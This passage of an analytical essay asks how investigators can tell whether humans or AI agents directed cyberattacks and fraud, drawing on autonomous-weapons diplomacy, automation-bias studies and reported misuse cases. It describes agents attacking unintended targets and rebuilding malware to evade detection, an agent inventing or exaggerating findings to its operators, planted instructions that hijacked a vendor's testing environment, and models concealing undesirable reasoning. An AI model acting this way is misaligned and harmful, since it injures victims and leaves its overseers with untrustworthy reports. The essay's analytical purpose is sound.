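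Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system runs and the further it ranges, and that the exception ignored this. The Chair's explanation sets no time limit, and Sari cites research that treats how long an assessment stays valid after a weapon is activated as an open question. An investigator should therefore note when a person chose a target as well as whether they did. If an operator drew up a list of companies in March and the agent reaches the end of it in June, one of the companies may have closed, and another business may have taken over its internet address.

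The rest of paragraph 25 is less useful for judging past events. The Chair stressed that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so a system is classified by what it can do, regardless of its purpose. Almost any hacking agent can choose a target, so almost all of them would fall into one category whatever their operators did. The exception for specific groups helps an investigator more because it depends on what people determined. Paragraph 25 also classifies weapons rather than measuring control, so a commander who falls within the exception may still have controlled the attack badly in every other respect.

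### Named victims, described victims and whoever is exposed

An operator who names the victims has chosen them, as GTG-1002's operators did. The Chair's wording covers people who plan or decide as well as those who carry out the attack, so the choice may come from a planner who never used the agent. AI may still have helped with the naming. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, the group with links to Russian espionage, used AI to gather public information and build target lists for deceptive emails. Anthropic also says that humans set the targets in its hacking cases in general. Both can be true of this group if its members picked from the lists. A name that somebody removed, added or moved up would be good evidence of that. If the operator gave the list back to the agent unchanged, the agent did most of the choosing.

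An operator can also name one target and hit another. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and "individuation", or confirming that the weapon is about to strike that same target. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, people named an invented company and the model attacked a real one with a matching web address. They had left individuation to the model, which got it wrong. Naming a target is strong evidence that the operator chose the victim only if the agent attacked the target the operator had in mind.

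A description of the targets leaves the agent more to decide. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) sets out the sequence for weapons. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met, all within an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. An instruction to rob small law firms with outdated mail servers works in much the same way. The operator chooses the kind of victim, and the agent picks the individual firms by reading websites and scan results, where a weapon would read heat or radar, and breaks in when it finds a match.

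Target descriptions differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. "Every member of the city's chamber of commerce" refers to an existing list, so an agent that attacks all of them only looks up the victims and doesn't select them. "Firms that are likely to pay" requires the agent to assess each firm. A judge could check whether a second person, given only the instruction and a public directory, would arrive at the same victims. If so, the operator in effect determined the group. This test goes further than the Chair's example of a formation that personnel have identified, because the operator may never have opened the directory. But it keeps the purpose of the distinction, which is to establish whether people or the system determined the members.

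In opportunistic scanning, the operator specifies a weakness to look for but not the victims. One French-speaking criminal whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Verified passwords and keys went straight to a group on the messaging service Telegram. The criminal used them, along with access tokens stolen from users of GitHub, where programmers store code, to break into most of the organisations the criminal is known to have breached.

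The nearest military parallel is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles in search of enemy radars. According to the Lieber Institute article, its users can launch it without knowing where any target is, and it dives on a radar whose signal matches a stored library. People filled that library with the signatures of hostile air-defence systems, so the Harpy searches only for enemies. A scan for leaked passwords will find a charity's as readily as a bank's, so the person who starts it has chosen even less about the targets than someone who launches a Harpy.

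But finding a victim and choosing one are separate steps. A person chose the victim if the criminal picked a company from the Telegram feed, however random the search had been, but not if an agent used each password as it arrived. The word "opportunistic" in an investigator's report doesn't show which of these happened.

Some victims come to the operation themselves. Neither the studio behind the fake dating apps nor its AI personas individually selected the 25,000 or more users, so the operation was more like a landmine than a drone searching for targets. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) discusses attacks whose planners set no specific time or place, so that sensors and stored profiles put the human decision into effect. The studio likewise decided in advance to deceive the people who would use the service. That human choice covered a whole class of people and left the agent no selection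 to make. The Chair's explanation does not obviously cover such a case, because it is based on the assumption that either people or the system picked out the targets.

### Victims found along the way

Agents also come across new targets while pursuing the ones they have. Weapons designers have faced the same problem. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that recognises types of target with a camera, follows its user's policy on whether to attack secondary targets, according to the Lieber Institute article. An operator can likewise tell an agent to use any password it finds for another company, or to stop and ask first. If the operator gave no such rule and nobody approved the move, the agent chose the new victim, even if the operator later welcomed the stolen data.

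The intended target of an attack may be a victim reached through an earlier one. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate specialised in breaking into companies to reach their customers' data, and took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider. In a separate case, Anthropic reports that an attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a software provider. Whether the operator chose those customers depends on the wording that divided delegates in Geneva. Under the Chair's explanation, "everyone this provider serves" could be a specific group because the operator defined it by picking the provider, while under Bangladesh's wording it would qualify only if the operator had identified each customer. If the agent sorted through the customers and took only the promising ones, it selected its own targets under either wording.

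An operation can harm people it does not target. When GTG-20006 broke into a North African government's technology authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records. The people in those records suffered a loss, but the group attacked one organisation. Under the law of war, a commander must similarly weigh the expected harm to civilians near a target without treating them as targets. A judge could count a person or organisation as a separate victim only if the operation acted against them directly, such as by logging in to their systems or sending them a threat. By that rule, GTG-20006's victims included both the hotel guests whose devices it tried to infect and the Wi-Fi companies it used to reach them.

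### The victim as a substitute for the attack

The target test carries over to civilian cases with little change because it does not require a war, a weapon or a lawful purpose. It depends on whether people chose the victim before the agent acted. The evidence is often in the operator's instructions. The test still applies if no victim's name appears in the logs, but the evidence is then incomplete, because the operator may have chosen one somewhere else.

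The unit is harder to transfer. The legal definition of an attack leaves out peacetime fraud, and civilian law has no agreed equivalent. Criminal courts count offences, but only to frame charges and set sentences, and the rules vary between countries. The judge therefore has to choose a unit, and for hacking and extortion the best available is probably the victim. This unit is small enough to prevent one approval from covering many acts that nobody assessed, but large enough for a person to have made a decision about it. A judge can also combine findings about individual victims to describe a campaign, but cannot recover those findings from a single judgment about the whole campaign.

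However, the number of victims depends on whom the judge counts. The theft from the software provider had one victim if the judge counts only the provider, more than 40 if the judge counts the corporate clients whose credentials the affiliate copied, and about 200 if the judge counts every customer that lost data. An operator who chose only the provider would have chosen every victim on the narrowest count and about one in 200 on the widest.

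The unit fits influence operations badly. Nobody can identify most readers of a fake news story, and its authors usually aim it at an audience rather than at particular people. The story itself would often be a better unit, because a person can decide what it claims and whom it should reach.

A per-victim count also seems to favour careless operators. An operator who names 30 firms has chosen 30 victims, while one who tells an agent to rob anybody it can has chosen none, although indiscriminate robbery is hardly better than selective robbery. In war, having chosen none of the targets counts against the commander, who has a duty to keep control, but a criminal could offer it as a defence. Article 36 feared that users of autonomous weapons would define the unit so broadly that one human judgement covered too much. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor would have a reason to define it broadly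 and the defendant a reason to define it narrowly.

That is a sound warning about what a court might infer from the count, but it does not make the count wrong. The careless operator did not choose the firms, and whether this lessens the blame is a separate question. A judge can reduce the risk of misreading by stating the counting rule in advance and reporting the campaign alongside the victims. Here, the judge would report that a person gave one instruction and that 30 firms were robbed, none of which that person chose.

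## Checking whether the human's approvals were informed decisions

An operator who names a company and then consents at several approval gates may have made several decisions or only one. An operator who consents merely because the agent asks adds nothing to the choice of target, for the same reason that pressing a fire button whenever a light comes on is not control. A judge therefore needs to find out what the operator was in a position to decide at each approval.

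### Four questions to ask about an approval

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggests guidance for the officials who review new weapons before an army adopts them. Reviewers would consider whether a commander could know enough about where and when the weapon might use force, and whether the commander would understand what else might match its target profile. They would also ask what information the weapon could send back while running, and whether that was enough for "an informed judgement about the continued operation of the system".

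Those reviewers have to predict how people will use a weapon, whereas an investigator can examine what a person did, including whether that person ever said no. Adapting the guidance to a past operation gives four questions.

| Question | Signs of a decision | Signs of a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | Raw results, or a report that named the target and the next step | A request to continue, with no details |
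| Could the operator understand it? | Questions or corrections that show a grasp of the report | Consent to steps whose effects the operator could not have described |
| Was there time to weigh it? | A delay that fits the length and difficulty of the material | Consent seconds after a long report arrived |
| Did the operator ever refuse or change anything? | A rejected plan, an added condition, a different choice of files | Unbroken consent, even to proposals with obvious mistakes |

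A clear "no" to either of the top two questions means the approval was not an informed decision, because nobody can make an informed decision about something they did not see or could not understand. Time and refusals are only evidence of whether the person used the information. An operator who never refused may simply have agreed with every proposal.

### What the operator saw

Anthropic gives an example of a break-in by GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group. The agent scanned the target and found a flaw that could let an attacker send requests through one of its servers. It then wrote code to exploit the flaw, tested it and produced a report. A person reviewed the findings and recommendations only after these steps, then approved the attack.

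That person had much more information than a light on a panel would give, because the proposal concerned a particular weakness at an organisation the group had named. But everything in the report came from the agent, and unless the operators opened the raw scan results, they saw only the weaknesses the agent had selected.

Davidovic regards a human's final sign-off on information that an agent has selected as little more than "window-dressing". That view seems too strong for the break-in, because the operators had already picked the victim and needed only a few facts to decide whether to go ahead. It fits the data theft better, because the agent sorted the stolen records by intelligence value before anyone chose what to keep, and people may never have read the files it ranked near the bottom.

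An agent can also influence which questions reach a person. Davidovic points out that even when programmers write explicit rules for consulting a human, the language model may have to interpret them. GTG-1002's operators authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If they left Claude to judge which systems were sensitive, Claude also decided when to ask them. An investigator should therefore read the approvals and also look for steps that should have been referred to the operator but were not.

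### When the report is wrong

Claude's exaggerated and invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign could have made the operators' approvals less informed, because people base decisions on what they believe is happening. Suppose an agent reports that it has found a payroll database, and the operator tells it to copy the files, which turn out to be old press releases. The operator's approval led to the theft of the press releases, but the operator had only decided to steal payroll records.

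Some errors in the agent's reports don't affect the operator's decision. If the agent claims to have ten working passwords and only six work, an operator who wanted it to try them all would have consented anyway. The judge can ask whether a correct report would have changed the operator's answer. It probably would have if the error was about who owns a server, at least for an operator with a particular victim in mind. It might have if the agent exaggerated the value of some files and the operator was short of time or worried about detection.

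According to Anthropic, Claude's false results meant that the attackers had to check carefully everything it claimed to have achieved. An operator who did so knew some things independently of the agent's reports. Logs might show the operator asking for raw output or telling the agent that a password had failed, but they would not record a login the operator tried by hand from another computer. Anthropic's figures for review time do not show how many minutes were spent checking. The false results are therefore a reason to doubt that GTG-1002's approvals were informed, but they do not prove that the operators relied on them.

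### Whether the operator could understand it

GTG-1002's members could probably understand what they read. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Its members had built their framework around standard security tools, so a report on a vulnerable server would have been familiar to them.

The operators behind the 34-hour theft of corporate credentials are a harder case, because Anthropic suspects that they often did not understand their victims' systems. This matters only for some decisions, so the judge should check whether the operator knew enough about the particular thing they approved. A person can decide that an agent should copy a company's customer list without knowing how a database works. But they cannot make an informed choice between two ways of getting in if they do not know that one of them might shut down the victim's order system.

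### Minutes of review against hours of work

Anthropic gives times for two of GTG-1002's tasks. The human share in the table is review time divided by the sum of review time and agent time.

| Task | Agent's work | Human review | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% | 14.3% |

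Pairing the shortest review with the longest run puts people's share at about 1 per cent, and pairing the longest review with the shortest run puts it at about 14 per cent. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the share would be about 3 to 5 per cent.

These percentages don't show whether a review was good enough. A ten-minute review is 14 per cent of the total time when the agent works for one hour and 4 per cent when it works for four, yet the person may read the same report and make the same choice. A judge should compare the review time with the number and difficulty of the things the person had to weigh.

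Two minutes can be enough for an informed approval, because much of the thinking can happen beforehand, as it does for Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot. An operator who chose a bank as the target last week, and now reads that the agent has found one way in, mainly needs to know that it is the right bank, that the method works and that it is unlikely to set off an alarm.

Twenty minutes can also be too little. In some networks, GTG-1002's agent catalogued hundreds of services and entry points. If an agent presented 300 of them for approval and the operator took ten minutes, each would get two seconds. The operator could decide to attack everything on the list but could not have considered each item. Extra time also helps little if the report is false and the operator has nothing to compare it with.

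### How readily people defer to a machine

A reviewer who has the facts and enough time may still accept whatever the machine recommends. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct.

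Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute the peak to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures measure reliance on AI, not error. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's advice.

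Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and counted the mistakes separately. They used only the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both percentages are lowered by including trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

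The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, but the gap remained after adjusting for this. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results but do not claim to have proved it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

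These experiments are a reason to check for automation bias in a particular case, but not to presume it, since most participants resisted wrong advice even with very little time. Identifying an aircraft from three features is also much simpler than assessing a report on a company's network. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for hackers, GTG-1002's operators had more reason to stay alert than people whose agent is almost always right.

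### Reported review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about rushed approvals concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to score people in Gaza by how closely they matched the characteristics of militants. Longreads (2024) quotes an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in which an intelligence source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune could not verify these anonymous accounts.

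At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the accuracy figure held across the list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them. The problem with such a review would therefore be what the analyst checked as much as how long it took, because 20 seconds is enough to check a target's sex but the analyst could not identify a male civilian that way.

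According to The Conversation, the Israeli military responded that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. This is a rule, whereas the anonymous sources described what people did, so both accounts could be true. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the accounts at least partly compatible and identifies the legal problem as whether anyone analyses and vets a name after the machine's initial screening.

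Kahn and colleagues go further and call the reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the results to the confidence level that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept from the system. If this is right, people made a considered decision when they set that level. But they were deciding how many mistakes to tolerate, and a commander who accepts one error in ten has not judged whether any particular person is a militant.

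In 2026 the American campaign against Iran raised the same concern on a larger scale. The US military reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps identify and rank targets. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that there were around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that some experts see human oversight becoming a rubber stamp. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

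A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer staff would mean less human attention per target. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is unclear how and to what extent the military used such tools in Iran.

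*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators found the United States had bombed a primary school in Minab on the first day, killing more than 170 people. The finding establishes who carried out the strike, but not what a reviewer saw or whether an AI system had proposed the target. To call the approval a rubber stamp, an outsider would need the review record, not the number of strikes that day.

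### What users of coding agents approve and refuse

Better records exist for ordinary users of Claude Code, the agent that GTG-1002 used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an individual action but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

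These testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, 910 of 1,053 people approved a plainly dangerous command, and a judge should hesitate to treat a recorded "yes" as proof that somebody read the request. An approval late in a long series deserves less weight than an early one.

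Approving one of GTG-1002's gates was more like approving a plan than an individual command. Each campaign had only a few gates, and each gate covered a whole stage of the work, so fatigue from repeated requests is a weak reason to dismiss the approvals. The high rejection rate for plans shows that users engage with choices of this size. But Anthropic describes only approvals by the group's operators and gives no count of refusals, which would be some of the best evidence of whether they were exercising judgement.

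Refusing a request is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of its work) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced people stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead.

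If so, an operator with no approvals on record may have paid closer attention than one with a hundred. But the reason for an interruption matters. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A correction shows that the operator had followed the work, whereas anyone at the screen could lose patience with a stalled program. The study covers one company's products, Claude classified the data, and most of the Claude Code work was programming, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often criminals intervene.

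Rejecting a system's output does not guarantee good judgement either. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Although the decision was disastrous, it is still evidence that humans were directing events.

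### European rules against token review

Lawmakers faced the same problem in civilian decisions about loans, jobs and public benefits. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on every result.

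Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 reject that manoeuvre and require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer's profile of a person and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

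In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to an earlier step, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. As with Davidovic's prosecutor, the person who signs may have contributed less to the outcome than the person or system that prepared the file.

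Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and decide to disregard or reverse a result. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces on camera, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

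The GDPR guidelines explicitly include the reviewer's authority, which the four questions could miss. A junior member of a criminal group might read a report, understand it and have plenty of time to think, but be under orders to approve whatever the agent proposes. The approval then carries out a superior's decision. A judge has reason to find out whether the reviewer was free to refuse before treating unbroken approval as agreement.

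### How much care a criminal owes

The four questions apply to a criminal as well as to a commander, because they concern what a person saw, understood and did, but the standard of adequate care only suits the commander. A commander has to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a lender's reviewer has to know enough to correct an unfair result, because both have a duty of care to other people. A fraudster has no duty to anyone to review an agent's work, so a judge would learn little about who directed that work by asking whether the fraudster had reviewed it properly.

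A narrower and more useful standard is whether the operator knew enough to foresee what the agent would do after the approval, and to whom. If an agent asks whether to send a ransom demand to a named hospital, an operator who reads the question and answers "yes" after five seconds meets this standard. An operator who answers "yes" to a bare request to continue, without having read the six hours of work above it, does not meet it unless earlier instructions had already made the next step clear.

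Criminals may also prefer not to know what the agent is doing, so that they can later say it chose the files. An operator might tell the agent to leave out the details, or switch off its requests for confirmation. An investigator should record either one as a human decision about supervision, with its date and wording. Such a decision does not mean that the operator considered and approved every later step.

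A criminal with no duty to anyone may still read an agent's report closely out of self-interest, because trying a bad password may alert the victim's security staff and worthless files will not sell.

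## Checking whether the human could limit, redirect or stop the operation

An operator's approval covers only the moments when an agent asks for it. The rest of the time, the operator can direct the agent by limiting it in advance, correcting it as it works or stopping it. The measures that diplomats drafted for weapons suggest three questions. Did anyone cap the operation's scope, duration and number of victims? Could the agent change its own goal or limits? Would an order to stop have arrived in time and reached every running copy of the agent?

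These questions concern what the operator was able to do, not how carefully the operator behaved. Pakistan drew this distinction in the last week of the Geneva talks, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act, and objected to wording that a diligent commander could satisfy no matter what the weapon could do. The distinction suits a criminal case because an investigator can establish what a thief was able to do without deciding how careful a thief ought to be.

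### Limits for software that has no location

A limit on where a weapon can operate has no direct equivalent for an AI agent, which can reach a server on another continent almost as quickly as one in the next room. A substitute should help predict whom the agent will affect, or at least limit the damage if the prediction is wrong.

For an AI agent, the closest substitute for a weapon's geographic limits is the set of systems and accounts it can reach. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker, GTG-50020, who kept a scope file for each target and used it to launch agents that worked in parallel. An investigator could compare such a file with the addresses the agents contacted. Unlike the area a drone is confined to, however, an agent's reach grows with every password it finds, so a list of permitted systems limits the agent only if a new password does not add a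 new system to the list. Either a list written into the agent's instructions or a firewall that the agent could not alter would show what the operator wanted, but the written list alone would not show that the operator could hold the agent to it.

A time limit is easy to set and check, but it restricts software less than it restricts a drone, which has limited fuel. At five requests a second, an agent makes 18,000 requests in an hour, and ten copies make 180,000. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, or one every three hours or so. An operator who lets an agent run for a weekend may therefore be allowing a whole campaign. The total running time of all the copies is a better measure of how much work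 the operator allowed. Elapsed time still matters because the operator's information gets older as the agent runs.

A computing budget would cap the total work of all the copies if the operator paid the bill, but many criminals don't. When GTG-50020 obtained a victim's AI access keys, the operation automatically switched to them. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Cost is also a poor measure of harm, since one cheap command can delete a database.

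*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a different sort of budget for military agents. Each action has a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent must pause for fresh human permission when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. In the paper's invented example, eight drones have a limit of 5 each and a joint limit of 25. Their separate limits add up to 40, so the group reaches the joint limit when the average drone has used just over 3 of its 5 points. The joint limit deals with copies that each stay within bounds but together do too much. However, somebody has to score the actions beforehand, and a thief doing the scoring would have little reason to count the harm to a victim.

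A cap on the number of victims corresponds to a cap on the number of engagements, which the Chair had removed from the weapons text. Denmark welcomed the removal, but Norway wanted the cap restored. Norway's delegate called requiring fresh permission after a set number of engagements a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's original judgement. The argument applies equally well to an AI agent, because an operator who tells it to rob five firms and then report has to make another decision before the sixth. The cap doesn't determine which five firms the agent robs, so it works best alongside a limit on the systems the agent can reach.

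A limit is evidence of direction only if the operator set it or relied on it. A usage quota that an AI company applies to every customer might end an operation after a day, but it reflects no decision by the operator. A lack of limits is also ambiguous, because the operator may watch the screen throughout and not need any, or may want as many victims as possible and have no reason to set them.

### When an agent can change its own limits

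The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS prohibited "significant" changes to a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks, recorded concern about that qualification. A later draft used "substantially", which the Chair replaced with "material" on 3 September 2026 because "substantially" was ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. "Material" is hardly clearer by itself. When the operation is a crime, a judge could treat a change as material if it affects who the victims are, what they lose or when the operation ends. Under this definition, adding a company to the target list would be material, but trying another password would not.

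Several governments opposed the rule itself. Israel argued that a system may lawfully update itself within bounds people have set, and wanted to forbid only changes that would violate international humanitarian law. The United States found the rule problematic practically and legally, and China thought it ruled out reliable human authorisation. These governments were objecting to limits on what an army may do. The drafted rule still helps to judge a fraud, because an investigator can compare what a person authorised with what the agent did, whether or not either was lawful. Israel's alternative would not help, because the original plan in a fraud is as unlawful as any change to it.

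Belgium wanted the draft to specify that the human who authorises a change to a weapon's parameters is "a human operating the system". Without those words, a weapon could propose new parameters to someone working for its manufacturer, who could then approve them. The same problem arises when an AI agent gets permission to widen its task from another agent, an automatic check or a stranger's message, because the agent then has an approval on record even though its operator has not made a decision.

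An agent's parameters are often stored in ordinary files, such as a target list, saved instructions or settings that determine which actions need consent. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains that logs can also include the model's reasoning. They may therefore show whether the operator or the agent added a name to the target list.

### Standing instructions and unattended repairs

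Operators can also authorise changes in advance. GTG-20006, the group linked to Russian espionage, had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it and then placed the undetected version on servers for use in live operations. The group might have directed each rebuild, or only foreseen that rebuilds would happen.

The group arguably directed the repairs, because it decided what would trigger them, what they had to achieve and what would happen to the result. The agents supplied the technique. Before the adoption of the weapons report, Turkey said it considered functions within previously authorised parameters acceptable, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to a United Nations transcript. This supports the case for direction, since rebuilding malware to avoid detection is a form of self-protection. Similarly, a shop owner who tells a guard to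 replace any broken lock has directed the replacement, even if the guard does it at night and never mentions it.

Alternatively, the group knew that repairs would happen but did not decide on any particular one. Norway told the Geneva talks that a judgement made before activation can sometimes be enough, but that the law also requires reassessment as circumstances change. Even the United States, which wanted looser rules, said it appreciated the concern about long gaps between a human judgement and a weapon's effects. A tool that agents have rebuilt five times may behave in ways its owners have never seen and could not have predicted, even if they knew it would be rebuilt.

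Turkey's reading does not settle the matter, because it is one government's understanding of what a non-binding text permits and sets no limit on how old or broad the human authorisation may be. A judge could look instead at what changed from one cycle to the next. If only the malware's code changed, and the purpose and victims were still those the group had chosen, the group directed the repair and its use. If the loop also brought in new victims, the group directed the repair but only foresaw that it would harm someone else.

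GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, ran a loop in which its agents searched for exposed systems, saved the results and used each round's findings to expand the next round's target set. Suppose a similar loop starts with ten organisations that a person named, and each sweep increases the total by half. After five sweeps it covers about 76 organisations, 66 of which nobody named. The operator authorised the growth and could foresee it, but did not choose the added organisations.

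But a scan is less serious than a theft, and people may still choose which organisations to break into. Anthropic says GTG-10007 scanned targets around the world but did hands-on work only against victims in China, which suggests that people made such a choice. The same account says the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, so the division may not have been strict.

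The date of the last human edit helps show whether a person was still directing the operation. GTG-20006's operator stepped in mainly to refine the email campaign's saved instructions, and a person who revises a workflow after seeing its results has in effect authorised it again. An investigator could count the cycles since the last edit. Two hundred cycles without an edit would make it less likely that the operator had considered the circumstances of the latest cycle. They would not prove that the operator had stopped directing the work, because a loop that runs well needs no revision.

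### Where the agent departs from the operator's direction

Suppose an operator tells an agent to copy a named retailer's customer list and leave the payment system alone. The agent might do any of the following.

| What the agent does | Example | Does the operator still direct it? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the means | It uses a stolen password when it could have exploited a software flaw | Yes, if the method serves the assigned goal | An instruction that sets the goal and leaves the method open |
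| Exceeds a stated limit | It logs in to the payment system | Not beyond the limit | The wording and date of the limit, and proof that the agent had it when it acted |
| Adopts a new target or goal | It moves on to the retailer's supplier | No, unless a person approved the move or a human rule determined it | The first mention of the supplier, and where it came from |
| Continues after the operator has gone | It is still copying new customer records a month after the last human message | Only as far as earlier instructions cover the work | The task's end date or end condition, and who set up any schedule |

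People use agents to choose the means of doing a task, but those choices can have results that nobody decided on. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent that, while doing a task its user had directed, made unintended changes to the user's computer and left it unusable.

Whether an agent exceeded a limit depends on how exact the limit was. Ezell and colleagues note that a request for a "concise" summary is open to interpretation, unlike a request for three sentences. "Don't attract attention" is similarly vague, so an agent that tries 500 passwords in an hour has arguably obeyed it, but would clearly have broken a cap of 100 attempts. If an agent reports that it has broken a limit by entering the payment system, and the human operator tells it to carry on, the human operator has removed the limit from that point.

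Someone other than the operator may have directed the agent to a new target. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into features of the system, such as its training; the context in which it works; and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. If the agent attacks the wrong retailer, it may have confused two similar names, judged the other retailer a better prospect or followed instructions that an outsider had planted on a web page. GTG-50020 used planted instructions against an AI vendor, whose automated testing environment then handed over its credentials. Although the vendor had set up the environment, the attacker was directing what the environment did with the credentials.

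The agent's recorded reasoning can help to distinguish these explanations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it appears in its actions. If, just before changing targets, the agent wrote that the supplier had the same data and weaker security, that would suggest the agent made the choice. The absence of such a note would prove much less, because research cited by Ezell and colleagues shows that models may hide undesirable behaviour if developers penalise them for reasoning about it.

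An operator's absence alone is also weak evidence. GTG-10007's research and collection systems kept working while their owners were away, apparently by design. A judge should find out whether the work had outlasted its purpose. For weapons, the United States proposed measures to deactivate a system, where feasible, once it no longer serves the purpose it was activated for. China mentioned that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. An AI agent may have no such end point unless its operator sets one. If it keeps sending threats after police have arrested the operator, the operator directed those threats only to the extent that the old instructions determined them.

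An agent that seems to have kept running after it was stopped may be a replacement. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a user could start another agent for the same purpose, with the same inputs and memory. The investigator would then need to combine both agents' logs and find out who started the new agent.

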